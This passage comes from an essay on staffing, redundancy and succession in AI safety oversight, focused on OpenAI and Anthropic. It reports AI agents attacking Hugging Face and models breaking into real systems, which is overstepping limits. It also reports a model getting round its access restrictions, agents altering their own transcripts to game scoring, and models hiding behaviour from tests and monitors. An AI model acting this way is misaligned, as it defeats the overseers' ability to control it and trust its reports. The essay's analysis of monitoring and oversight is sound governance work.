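| Any one of three | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| All of three | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| Any two of three | 2.8% | 2.8% |

Only the two-of-three rule beats a single overseer on both counts, and it avoids the weaker bargaining position that comes with giving two people a veto each. But it requires three qualified people for every task, and some companies may not have them.

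Armed forces have the same difficulty with nuclear weapons. In a passage quoted in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, the political scientist Scott Sagan says Americans in the Cold War demanded that their weapons always work, even after a devastating attack, but never detonate by accident or be launched without authorisation. Sagan thought the military had done better than anyone should have expected, though worse than people knew.

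An AI company can use different rules for stopping and continuing work. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, proposes letting either technical staff or leaders call an emergency pause in a government-run AI project. Going past a formal checkpoint would require a positive case that the next stage was safe. Letting several people stop the work can cause false alarms. If ten people can each call a pause, and each has a 2% chance of doing so mistakenly in a given month, the project has an 18% chance of at least one needless pause that month. That may be acceptable if a review can end the pause within a day, but not if the review takes six weeks.

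### Why overseers tend to leave together

The 1% figure assumes the absences are unrelated. Suppose instead that when one overseer is gone, the other has a 50% chance of being gone too. The chance of having nobody is then 0.1 × 0.5 = 5%, five times as high. Absences can be linked because two overseers may report to the same bad manager, lose their jobs in the same reorganisation, or get offers from the same rival in one hiring round.

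When work needs both overseers, it stalls less often if their absences tend to overlap, 15% of the time instead of 19%. But joint approval protects less when they tend to make the same mistakes. If one overseer's mistaken approval makes the other 50% likely to approve as well, joint approval lets through 5% of dangerous models instead of 1%.

The 2024 departures from OpenAI were related. The company dissolved Sutskever and Leike's team "almost instantly" when they left, according to Lawfare, and Fortune (2024) names eight more safety researchers who left afterwards, including Schulman. These researchers may have followed their leaders or disliked the same things about the company. Either way, OpenAI could not have counted on them as independent backups.

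In another case, Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for highly capable AI, resigned, and the company dissolved his team. Futurism reports that his close colleague Rosie Campbell then left, partly because he had gone. A staff list drawn up a month earlier would have counted them as two people without showing that one's departure could lead to the other's.

Technical safeguards can also share a cause of failure. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. All three happened because an outside evaluator had misconfigured its test environment, which gave the models internet access. Anthropic had also switched off the models' usual cyber safeguards to see what they could do, so much depended on the environment being sealed.

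A company can make failures less likely to happen together, though not independent. It can stagger holidays, put two testers under different managers, or have an outside group repeat the most important tests. Hastings-Woodhouse wants one team to estimate risks and a separate team to manage them. These measures don't help much when a rival is hiring from the whole field.

### Control rooms, nuclear weapons and cockpits

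American regulations set a minimum crew for nuclear power stations. A station with one running reactor needs at least two senior operators and two operators on site for every shift, all licensed for that plant. One senior operator must be in the control room, and another licensed person must be at the controls. If someone is unexpectedly absent, the station typically has two hours to restore the full crew. The rule guards against illness, overload and one person's mistakes.

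The minimum staffing rule also gives reactor operators leverage, because a nuclear station that can't fill a shift can't legally keep running. Training a new operator can take 18 months or more. Power companies therefore keep more licensed people than the minimum, including some managers, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspects their plans for strikes. An AI regulator that made a minimum number of testers a condition of release would need to consider strikes too.

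The American military's two-person rule guards against sabotage and unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. It forbids anyone to be alone with a weapon, and both people must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. An office can easily fail to meet that second requirement, because the other signatory may be an executive who can't interpret the test results. The rule also covers only the people who handle weapons or carry out orders, not the president, who can order a launch alone.

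American airlines have to fly with at least two pilots. One flies while the other watches the instruments, and either can land the aircraft if the other collapses. Because a flight can't leave with only one pilot, airlines keep reserve pilots on call in case one is sick.

A second pilot is less effective against a colleague who means harm. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot waited until the captain left the cockpit, locked the door and crashed the aircraft, killing all 150 people on board. Airlines had strengthened cockpit doors after September 2001 to keep hijackers out.

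Second pilots also miss many errors. In 1994 the US National Transportation Safety Board reviewed 37 serious airline accidents in which the crew's actions had played a part. In 31 of them, a crew member had failed to notice or challenge another's error. The board looked only at accidents, so its figures leave out flights on which the second pilot spoke up in time.

### Sagan's warning about adding people

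In response to the attacks of September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear facilities. Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that the extra guards could make the facilities less secure.

Backups hide faults. If a deputy quietly repairs a safety lead's mistakes, the tests come out right and nobody learns that the safety lead has stopped checking the logs. Extra people also make an organisation more complicated, and any of them can cause a new failure. Arms Control Wonk (2009) applied the idea to Pakistan, where a second nuclear arsenal outside the usual depots could have created new dangers.

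People may also take less care when they know someone else is checking. In August 2007, American airmen mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber, which flew them from North Dakota to Louisiana. Several people in turn had skipped checks that would have revealed the warheads, and about 36 hours passed before anyone noticed.

Finally, an organisation that feels safer may take more risks. An AI company with two test teams might release models more often, or connect them to more sensitive systems, because it trusts the teams to catch any problem.

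Suppose, for illustration, that a lone tester catches 90% of dangerous flaws. Two equally careful testers working independently would together catch 99%. If each relaxes and catches only 75%, together they still catch about 94%. They do worse than the lone tester only if each falls below about 68%, so carelessness has to be severe to cancel the benefit of a backup.

But the effects can add up. With two relaxed testers, the company misses 6.25% of flaws instead of the 10% it missed with one. If it then feels safe enough to go from six releases a year to ten, it will miss slightly more flaws a year than it did with one tester. The second tester helps even less if both tend to miss the same flaws.

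Matthew Bunn published a commentary, *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004), in the same issue of the journal. He and Sagan later wrote their guide to insider threats, in which they advise organisations not to rely on any single protective measure. Sagan's argument is therefore better read as advice on how to add people than as a case against adding them. Two testers can write down their conclusions before comparing them, which makes it harder for either to rely on the other. A manager can record what the deputy had to correct. The board can refuse to relax the release schedule or the safety thresholds just because the team has grown.

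### David Robinson's case for nuclear-style care

The best-known appeal for AI companies to learn from these industries is "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken" (The Atlantic, 3 October 2026), an essay by David Robinson, who had overseen OpenAI's safety reports. Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) reported its main claim, that advanced AI needs safeguards more like those of nuclear power and aviation.

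Robinson objected to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a system, looking for problems and strengthening the safeguards in response. He argued that this "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures get bigger as the models become more capable. He wanted enough slow planning and redundancy that one person's inevitable mistake couldn't lead to disaster. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reports that he wrote that in three and a half years at the company, he had never met a colleague with experience of keeping aircraft, reactors or the financial system safe. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote, as quoted in Constantin's *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (2026).

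He also said he hadn't stayed to push for changes because he and his colleagues were so busy with launches that they rarely had time to consider big ones. On a team that busy, the designated backups may be too busy to step in. Suppose a deputy is absent 10% of the time and busy with another urgent job for half of the rest. She is then unavailable 55% of the time, and the chance that neither she nor the safety lead can do an urgent task rises from 1% to 5.5%. Redundancy requires some people to have spare time, which a company in a race may see as waste.

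One of Robinson's examples was a partial failure. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI tightened its security after its agents attacked Hugging Face, but a model in training later got round the limits on its internet access. OpenAI had designed its monitoring system to shut the model down automatically, but the system only alerted staff. The incident can be cited as proof that a backup works, because staff were alerted, or as proof that the access limits and automatic shutdown don't. The Hudson Institute, discussing false alarms of nuclear attack, says Sagan called this problem "the catch 22 of close calls".

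OpenAI replied that it doesn't let its models become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. It also said it was strengthening security in its research and testing, working more with outside evaluators, and improving real-time monitoring. There was some evidence that it holds models back, as Constantin reports that in the same week OpenAI shelved the launch of an Astra model that had failed its safety tests. But holding back a model doesn't address Robinson's complaint about how many people are available to check the next one.

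Some online commenters dismissed Robinson as one more employee who had found his conscience after earning his money, and he acknowledged that he had hired a public relations firm. This may be a reason to question his motives, but it doesn't affect whether a company with more slack would make fewer mistakes.

A better objection is that AI lacks the settled designs and long accident records of the older industries. Reactor engineers know many of the ways a cooling system can fail, and a licensing exam can test whether an operator knows how to respond to each. A leading AI company may replace its best model within months, and nobody has a complete list of what could go wrong with the new one. A regulator also can't certify a crew to maintain a property that no one can define. Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* finds Robinson's proposal reasonable but doubts whether "alignment", the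 goal of making AI act in line with human values, is a clear enough idea to work with.

Robinson partly agrees. He wrote that there is still no full definition of alignment and that models may recognise tests and disguise their behaviour, so he wants new science before companies build much stronger models. He also thinks the lack of an accident record is a reason for more caution. He cited Paul Christiano, who had recently joined OpenAI's board and warned of a near-term risk of irreversibly losing control of AI. Much of what the nuclear industry learned came from accidents. The United States adopted its minimum crew rule in 1983, four years after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, but an AI company might not get the chance to make changes after an accident.

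The objection is much stronger against copying the older industries' technical standards than against copying their staffing. A company can have two people who are able to investigate a model's failure, and keep at least one of them available at all times, without knowing in advance how the model will fail.

### Monitors that don't resign

AI monitors could do some of the oversight work. They don't fall ill, ask for a raise or leave for a rival, and they can read far more than people can. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to review 50 petabytes of records for signs of unintended activity by its agents.

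Automation has already replaced human effort in one kind of test. Anthropic had been paying members of the public to find ways round the filters that stop its models from helping with biological weapons. It aimed to build an internal method that would find at least as much as the hundreds of participants combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, an automated system met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. The system makes each outside tester less important, but it may keep overlooking a weakness that someone in a large and varied group might notice.

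A monitor also has to be running to catch an attack. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face attack, in which the company says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The monitor reads a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, but it wasn't running at the time. Nobody can test OpenAI's claim, but if it is right, the attack succeeded because of people's decision about when to use the monitor.

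Agents may also alter their written reasoning. The agents in the attack looked for ways to alter their own transcripts because they believed they would be scored. METR found small alterations in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and couldn't rule out that it had missed more skillful ones. An AI monitor and a human investigator who read the same altered transcript can both be wrong for the same reason, so they are not independent backups.

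Some monitors instead examine a model's internal activity, using methods from interpretability, the study of how a model works inside. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic wants these urgently because its Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and because OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Anthropic already uses such monitors, but Lindsey's team does not think they are reliable enough yet to be a primary line of defence.

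They can still be valuable as a second check. Suppose a monitor that reads written reasoning misses 10% of bad behaviour, and one that reads internal activity misses 40%. If the misses are unrelated, only 4% of bad behaviour gets past both. A company that dismissed its reviewers because it had the second monitor would be relying on it as far more than a second check.

As with automated research, the key person is then whoever can check the results. That person has to judge whether an odd internal signal means deception, and notice when a new model has made the monitor useless. Few people have this skill. When OpenAI held talks with the interpretability company Goodfire about buying it or working with it, Sam Altman was particularly interested in the work of one researcher there, Nick Cammarata, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam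 Altman’s Eye*. Interest like this gives a specialist good outside options, though it doesn't prove that Cammarata is irreplaceable.

The people who take over when a monitor fails also need practice. In 2009, ice blocked all three of Air France flight 447's airspeed sensors, which were the same model and failed together. The autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, who had rarely flown by hand at that altitude, stalled the aircraft and crashed, killing all 228 people on board. Overseers who have spent a year approving a monitor's conclusions might find it similarly hard to investigate without one.

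### Procedures, cross-training and rotation

Written procedures are the cheapest form of backup, but they go out of date whenever someone changes the test system without updating them. The person who wrote them is also a poor judge of whether they are complete, because she fills the gaps from memory. A better check is for a colleague to run the test using only the written procedures while she is on holiday.

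American regulators encourage banks to keep employees in sensitive jobs away from work for two consecutive weeks each year, because many frauds need constant attention to stay hidden. Two weeks without its safety lead would also show an AI company which tasks stop when she is away. Her absence would take up about an eighth of the time between major releases, if those come every 110 days.

People cross-trained in each other's jobs forget the skills they don't use. An American reactor operator has to work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter to keep a licence active. A deputy who led the testing for every third release would do so only once every 11 months, and a less experienced person would be in charge each time.

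Suppose the safety lead catches 90% of dangerous flaws, a practised deputy 80%, and an unpractised one 50%. If the deputy leads every third release for practice, the average catch rate falls from 90% to about 87% while both are there. If the safety lead leaves, it falls to 80% instead of 50%. On these invented figures, the company catches more flaws on average by giving the deputy practice if there is more than a one-in-ten chance that the safety lead will be gone. That threshold is lower if she reviews the deputy's work. The company also has to give the deputy access to sensitive systems, which adds some insider risk.

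Rotation moves people to different jobs on a schedule, so nobody remains the only one who understands a system. It can also keep an overseer from growing too close to the people she checks. For that reason, American law requires the lead partner on a public company's audit to leave that role after five years.

Rotating testers means losing experience. If a tester needs six months to learn a company's systems, learning takes up half of a one-year posting but only a sixth of a three-year one. The research on inventors suggests that close working partnerships take even longer to build. A team of three can limit the loss by rotating one person a year, so that two people who know the work are always there to teach the newcomer.

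## How companies assign oversight roles and fill them again

Training a successor achieves little if the company then shrinks the job. An AI company can fill a safety post within a day and still weaken it by splitting up the work, adding a manager above it, or leaving the new head with a temporary title for months. No regulator has to approve these changes. British banks face much stricter rules, which could serve as a model for good succession.

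### The rules for senior managers at British banks

The UK introduced its Senior Managers Regime in March 2016, after a parliamentary commission found that top bankers had escaped blame for the financial crisis by pleading ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. A bank now needs a regulator's approval before anyone starts work in certain senior posts, including chief executive, head of risk and head of compliance. Each of these managers has a statement of responsibilities listing what they answer for. If the bank breaks a rule in that area, the regulator can fine the manager for not taking reasonable steps to prevent it.

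When a manager leaves, the regime also requires the bank to take all reasonable steps to give the successor the information needed for the job. The regulators suggest in their guidance that the departing manager write a handover note. A bank that wants to shrink the job has to send the regulators a revised statement, so it can't do this without their knowledge. A bank also needs its board's consent to remove its head of risk.

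The original rules let someone without regulatory approval cover an unexpected absence for up to 12 weeks. The regulators could take up to three months to approve a permanent successor, so the 12 weeks could end before they decided. In 2025 they proposed letting the substitute stay until their decision, provided the bank applied for the successor's approval within the 12 weeks.

Four questions based on these rules make a simple succession test for an AI company:

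1. Is there a named deputy who could take over at once?
2. Does the departing person leave a written handover?
3. Does the successor have the same authority, including the same access to the board?
4. Is there a rule for who decides while the post is empty, and for how long?

The first question goes beyond the banking rules. Those rules don't require a deputy, though the 12-week limit gives a bank good reason to have one.

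It is hard to say how well the regime works because regulators have fined few people under it. This could mean that managers behave better or that regulators seldom catch them. In the best-known case, regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 in 2018 for trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower. A three-month wait for approval would also suit AI companies badly, since one may issue a major release every 110 days. But the succession test doesn't need a regulator, and a company could meet most of it by adding a page to its safety policy.

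### Turnover in OpenAI's safety posts

Two of OpenAI's safety posts have mattered most since 2023. The head of preparedness assesses whether the company's models could help cause a catastrophe. The head of safety systems is responsible for the wider work of making models behave safely, which by 2026 included the preparedness tests.

| Post | Holder | Time in post | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
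| Preparedness | Aleksander Mądry | October 2023 to July 2024 | OpenAI moved him to research on reasoning |
| Preparedness | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | July 2024 to March 2025 | He joined a healthcare team as an "intern" |
| Preparedness | No single head | March 2025 to February 2026 | OpenAI hired a new head from Anthropic |
| Preparedness | Dylan Scandinaro | From February 2026 | Unclear after the changes of July 2026 |
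| Safety systems | Lilian Weng | 2023 to 2024 | She left the company in November 2024 |
| Safety systems | Johannes Heidecke | 2024 to July 2026 | His departure came with a reorganisation |
| Safety systems | Saachi Jain | From July 2026 | She began as interim head |

Mądry and Candela each stayed for eight or nine months, long enough for about two major releases. OpenAI announced neither change. Candela revealed his on LinkedIn about three weeks after switching jobs, and the company then explained that it had moved decisions about risk to its Safety Advisory Group, a staff committee led at the time by Sandhini Agarwal. The committee's chair was to rotate every year, so everyone would at least know when the next handover was due. But OpenAI's framework didn't name the committee's members, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the next chair already knew the work.

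The board's safety committee lost experienced people just as quickly. When OpenAI set it up in May 2024, five of its members were senior technical staff. Three of them, Mądry, Weng and John Schulman, had left their posts by mid-November.

In December 2025 Sam Altman advertised for a new head of preparedness at $555,000 a year plus shares. The salary was large, but far less than rivals were offering the best model builders. When Scandinaro arrived in February, the post had been without a single holder for about ten of its first 27 months, and OpenAI had kept releasing models throughout. A head of preparedness therefore can't have gained much bargaining power by threatening to quit.

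### The merger of July 2026

OpenAI made a larger change when Heidecke left. Stan reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (2026) that Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, in the new post of vice-president of research and safety. Jain was to run safety systems while the company looked for a permanent head. By Stan's count, this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader.

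The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after the company's agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team" (quoted in Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026). The company said its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. It called her "our head of safety", without the word "interim", and didn't mention a head of preparedness. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

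Both sides describe much the same arrangement, in which senior staff divide the work by subject, and they disagree mainly about whether that still counts as a team. The tasks have survived, since each subject has someone responsible for it. Most of the people have too, because nobody seems to have lost a job in the July change, according to Constantin. (OpenAI's dismissal of three other safety researchers came in October.)

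It is less clear who now considers all of a model's risks together. Suppose a model is fairly good at hacking and at hiding its reasoning, but not good enough at either to alarm the specialist responsible. Each specialist might pass it, even though the combination could be dangerous. Jain is the obvious person to notice this, which makes her harder to replace than any of the specialists. Dividing the work by subject also gives each specialist a veto over a release, unless someone else can do their assessment.

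There is a real case for merging safety with research, because safety staff who work alongside researchers can see a model early and get its training changed, while a separate team may discover a flaw after the launch date is fixed. But the merger also makes Glaese weigh research progress against safety within one job, which the EU Code's example arrangement avoids. Glaese has worked on alignment herself and may well take objections seriously, but the reporting line also has to work under whoever holds the post next.

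An interim title can weaken a safety head for a similar reason. Someone who hopes to get the job permanently will hesitate to annoy the people who decide, who in this case run research.

OpenAI has independent oversight higher up in its structure. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes who can stop a release. The Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or someone he designates decides. The Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the nonprofit foundation that controls the company, can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. An agreement with California's attorney general confirmed this power in October 2025. The foundation can also appoint and remove every director of the commercial company.

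This is a strong veto on paper, and neither Heidecke's departure nor the merger changed it. But its independence depends on a few people. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, where "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits", the law professor Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano joined that board in September 2026 and attends the company's meetings without a vote.

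The committee also has to learn about a problem before it can act, and much of its information presumably comes from staff who now report to a research executive. OpenAI could reduce this dependence by adopting a rule from banking and requiring the committee's consent to remove the head of safety.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic puts more of the responsibility on one named person. Its Responsible Scaling Officer oversees the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Under the October 2024 version, the officer and the chief executive together decided whether a model was safe enough to deploy, and had to share their decision with the board and the company's trust before deployment. The officer also received staff reports of breaches, told the board about serious ones, and checked that the work had enough resources. Anthropic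 has since revised the policy.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, was its first responsible scaling officer. Jared Kaplan, another co-founder and the chief science officer, took over in October 2024. McCandlish stayed at the company, which made the handover easy because Kaplan could keep asking him questions. Anthropic also advertised for a head of responsible scaling to help with the work, but its 2024 policy named no deputy who could give the officer's approval if Kaplan were suddenly unavailable.

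Because Kaplan is a founder, a product manager can't easily ignore him, and nobody can pressure him by threatening his next grant of shares. But he also has an enormous stake in the company's success. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, each co-founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares and has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Those shares are worth about $20 billion at the offer price of $83. If delaying a release lowered the share price by 1%, his holding would lose about $200 million, including about $40 million from the 20% he hasn't pledged to give away.

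The chief executive, Dario Amodei, is a co-founder with a similar stake, so the two approvals may not be very independent. Someone with no shares might be more willing to delay, but would probably have less influence over the researchers.

The prospectus is vaguer about releases than the policy. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he didn't think he had seen any explicit requirement to leave release decisions to the board. If the officer and the chief executive both want to release a model, the board's main protection is its power over the chief executive, so who picks the directors matters a great deal.

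### Three groups with a say over Anthropic's board

Anthropic's board has seven seats. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of up to five trustees with no financial interest in the company, elects four directors. Shareholders elect the other three in a general vote, which the founders control.

The founders' control comes from a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the general vote and no right to profits. A company owned by seven co-founders holds the share. A majority of the seven decides how to vote it, so any four of them control it (Wise, *Anthropic IPO Live*, 2026). Kaplan and McCandlish are among the seven. Ben Mann is not, although people often call him a co-founder (Dina, *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*, 2026).

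Employees other than the co-founders get Class E shares, which also carry no right to profits. Anthropic told investors that holders of these shares could vote "only on certain limited matters". The Chinese-language *Anthropic上市在即* (凤凰网, 2026), drawing on a TechCrunch report, describes one such matter, which concerns the trust. One of the trust's four directors is a "designated" director. If the trust fills that seat, or removes the director without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the decision and send it to a vote of the employees.

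According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the final prospectus of November kept the extra approval for one of the four seats. That seat can decide who has a majority, because the trust and the founders can each count on choosing three directors. If each group of three votes together, the designated director decides every dispute between them and has as much power as either group by the Shapley calculation.

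Mowshowitz seems to mean this when he concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. But the employees vote only if the nominating committee refuses the trust's choice, and they have no say over the trust's other three seats. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Daniela Amodei, the company's president and a co-founder, sits on the committee, so it isn't independent of the founders. Nasdaq's rules normally require independent members, but they exempt companies that a single holder controls, and Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board.

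It is hard to predict how the employees would vote. OpenAI's staff, many of whom had shares to sell, sided with their chief executive against the directors in November 2023. Anthropic's staff also own shares and might prefer a director who is keen to release models, or they might defend a cautious director whom the trustees found inconvenient. Either way, the vote gives them a formal way to exert influence, while OpenAI's employees could do so only by threatening to leave.

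### Can shareholders dissolve the trust?

Before the share sale, the best-known threat to the trust came from investors. According to a paper that Fortune (2026) discussed in June, a supermajority of investors could terminate it. Under an older charter, quoted in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, one route to such a change required the agreement of several classes of shareholders, and another required 85% of the voting power, excluding the trust's own share.

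By October 2026 the charter no longer contained an override of this kind. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) found that converting the trust's share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent. The writer presumed that the unpublished trust agreement still gave shareholders some way to dissolve the trust. A separate voting agreement, also unpublished, might limit whom the trust can choose as directors.

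If an 85% rule did survive, outside investors could no longer meet it alone, because they hold at most 49.9% of the general vote. The founders, with 50.1%, would need another 34.9%, or about 70% of the outside investors' votes. Amazon and Google would have little influence, because their large holdings are in Class N shares, which have no general vote.

The founders' share protects the trust from investors but also gives the founders more leverage over it. Investors who wanted faster releases would have to persuade at least four founders. If the founders also wanted faster releases, the trust would lose its main protection.

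The trust can also weaken without anyone attacking it. According to Zinner, the trustees choose new trustees by majority vote, after notifying the nominating committee, and each trustee serves a one-year term that can be renewed without limit. With four trustees in place, three votes are enough to appoint a fifth. A trustee who annoys the others may therefore struggle to win another term, and no outsider can correct the group if it gradually fills with like-minded people. Frazier called the reliance on five people "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

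### Empty seats and departing founders

The trust has been slow to fill vacancies. In 2023 Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority of the company's board within four years. The trust reached that majority in April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan became a director, according to a company statement quoted by Kingston, a professor of business ethics. Jay Kreps, another of the trust's directors, resigned in May, and his seat was still empty in late October.

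That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. Under the charter at the time, loops found, the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. So for most of the first six months in which the trust controlled a majority of seats, its appointees were not a majority of the sitting directors, and Dario Amodei held the casting vote. There is no sign that the board ever split along these lines. The trust could have regained its majority by choosing another director, but it had no deadline for doing so.

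Of the first five trustees, only Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, remains. Christiano, another of the five, left in 2024 for a government post and then joined OpenAI's foundation, so Anthropic and OpenAI have drawn on the same small pool even for their highest overseers. Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, is also a trustee. Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, joined in June 2026, and the physicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October, as Kahn reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (2026). The fifth place was vacant.

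In 2023, the lawyers who helped design the trust described its members as experts in AI and ethics (*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance). Mowshowitz thinks the trust now looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Governance expertise may be enough for choosing directors, which takes judgement about people, but a lack of AI safety expertise would be a handicap if the trustees had to decide for themselves whether a risk report was sound.

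As founders leave, the rest become more powerful. Controlling the Class F share takes four of the seven members, but only three if five remain. If three remain, two people control 50.1% of the vote. An even number of members can also deadlock, in which case, Lichtenberg reports, the share votes in the same proportions as the public's shares. If one of the seven founders resigned, the remaining six could therefore split evenly and leave the decision to ordinary shareholders.

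The Class F share disappears once the number of remaining founders has been below three for 90 days. The trust's share has no expiry date, so the trust would then have the most power on the board. According to KSL, the directors would also divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms. This would protect directors from losing their seats at the next annual vote, whether they had made an unpopular safety decision or were bad at the job.

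All this may take a long time. Dina notes that the founders can name successors in a confidential, ranked order. This is the closest either company comes to naming a deputy, but its value is limited because investors and the public can't judge successors whose names they don't know. One of those successors could inherit a vote in the group that chooses three directors.

### Who can block whom

OpenAI's most important formal veto applies to the release of a model, while Anthropic's rules mainly govern who joins the board.

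| Decision | Who makes it | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI releases a model | The chief executive or a designate | The foundation's Safety and Security Committee |
| OpenAI appoints a head of safety | Company executives | No public veto |
| Anthropic releases a model (2024 policy) | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Either of the two; the board through its power over executives |
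| Anthropic fills the three general seats | The founders, with 50.1% of the vote | Nobody, unless the founders deadlock |
| Anthropic fills three of the trust's seats | The trust | No public veto |
| Anthropic fills the designated seat | The trust | The nominating committee, followed by an employee vote |
| Anthropic fills a place on the trust | The remaining trustees | No public veto |

OpenAI's committee can stop a dangerous release without dismissing anyone. Anthropic's trust has no reported power to do this. Its directors can change the management, which is a bigger threat but slower and clumsier to carry out, as OpenAI's directors found. Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee, whose two members are Narasimhan and Chris Liddell. Reports on the prospectus don't mention any power for this committee to halt a release.

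OpenAI's chief executive can approve a release without any safety officer's agreement, but the committee can veto it. Anthropic's 2024 policy gave that veto to someone inside the company who knows the technology well. A combination of the two would be stronger than either.

### How the two companies do on the succession test

| Requirement | OpenAI's head of safety | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | Anthropic's trust and the directors it elects |
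|---|---|---|---|
| Named deputy | None announced before Heidecke left | Not public | Not public |
| Written handover | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| Unchanged authority | Unclear, because safety now reports to a joint head of research and safety | Mostly, because a written policy sets the duties | Yes for the trust's right to four seats, with a check on one |
| Rule for a vacancy | An interim head, with no public time limit | Not public | The trustees choose, with no reported deadline |

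Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic clearly passes this test. OpenAI filled Heidecke's post at once, at least temporarily, but changed the structure around it. Anthropic has defined its officer's authority more firmly in writing, but its trust left a decisive board seat empty for months. The 90-day limit on the founders' share is the only fixed deadline in the publicly known arrangements, and it is slightly longer than the banks' 12 weeks.

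Some of the blanks may be cases where a company follows good practice but hasn't published it. Heidecke may have left excellent notes, and Kaplan may have a deputy whom everyone at Anthropic knows. Companies also have reasons not to publish such details, since rivals could use a list of deputies to choose whom to hire, and spies could use it to find people to recruit. A company could give the names to its board and to regulators in confidence, and publish only that each post has a deputy and how long the deputy may serve.

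The vacancy rule needs the most care, because forbidding any release while a safety post is empty would let anyone in the post stop the company's revenue by resigning. If the authority instead passes automatically to a deputy who has already done the job, a resignation doesn't stop releases, and the company can't use it to avoid a safety check. The deputy should be able to refuse a release on the same terms as the permanent head. A 12-week limit on this arrangement would cover about three-quarters of the time between major releases, so a company would rarely make two major releases under a temporary head.

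### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The safety frameworks that the other large American developers published in 2025 relied less on individual posts. Google DeepMind's framework gave the main decisions to corporate governance bodies, such as its AGI Safety Council, and Meta's gave them to senior decision-makers. A council handles succession more easily because it can keep meeting after one member leaves, but that member may have been the only one who could interpret a test for deception.

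xAI, which SpaceX bought in February 2026, came closest to the banks' approach. Its framework of August 2025 said it intended to give separate risk owners responsibility for dangers such as weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. It didn't name them or say who would replace them, so the public would have no way of knowing if one of the posts was empty.

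## Overseers in government and outside evaluators

Outsiders can't tell from a safety framework whether a post is empty, so someone with access has to check. Governments and independent evaluators could do this, but they recruit from the same small pool as the companies, and the companies choose much of what they see.

### Three government institutes and what they pay

The UK set up its AI Security Institute in 2023. By 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66 million a year. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, came from Google DeepMind, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, came from OpenAI. The institute can attract them partly because it adds a technical allowance to ordinary civil service pay. The top grade it advertised in 2025 paid £145,000, made up of a £68,770 basic salary and a £76,230 allowance. But OpenAI offered its head of preparedness about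 three times as much in salary, plus shares.

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which began as the US AI Safety Institute. Congress allowed it up to $10 million for 2024, roughly an eighth of the British budget. The cap on ordinary federal salaries is just below $200,000, though a special rule for critical posts can raise it to about $250,000. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director, left in February 2025 and soon joined Anthropic. Paul Christiano, who led the institute's safety work, is now on the board of OpenAI's foundation.

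Lucilla Sioli, a long-serving Commission official, became the first director of the EU AI Office in 2024. The office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but they included lawyers, economists and policy officials. It hired many of its technical specialists as contract agents, whose basic pay started at roughly €50,000 a year. These contracts normally last six years at most, so the office may lose even people who want to stay.

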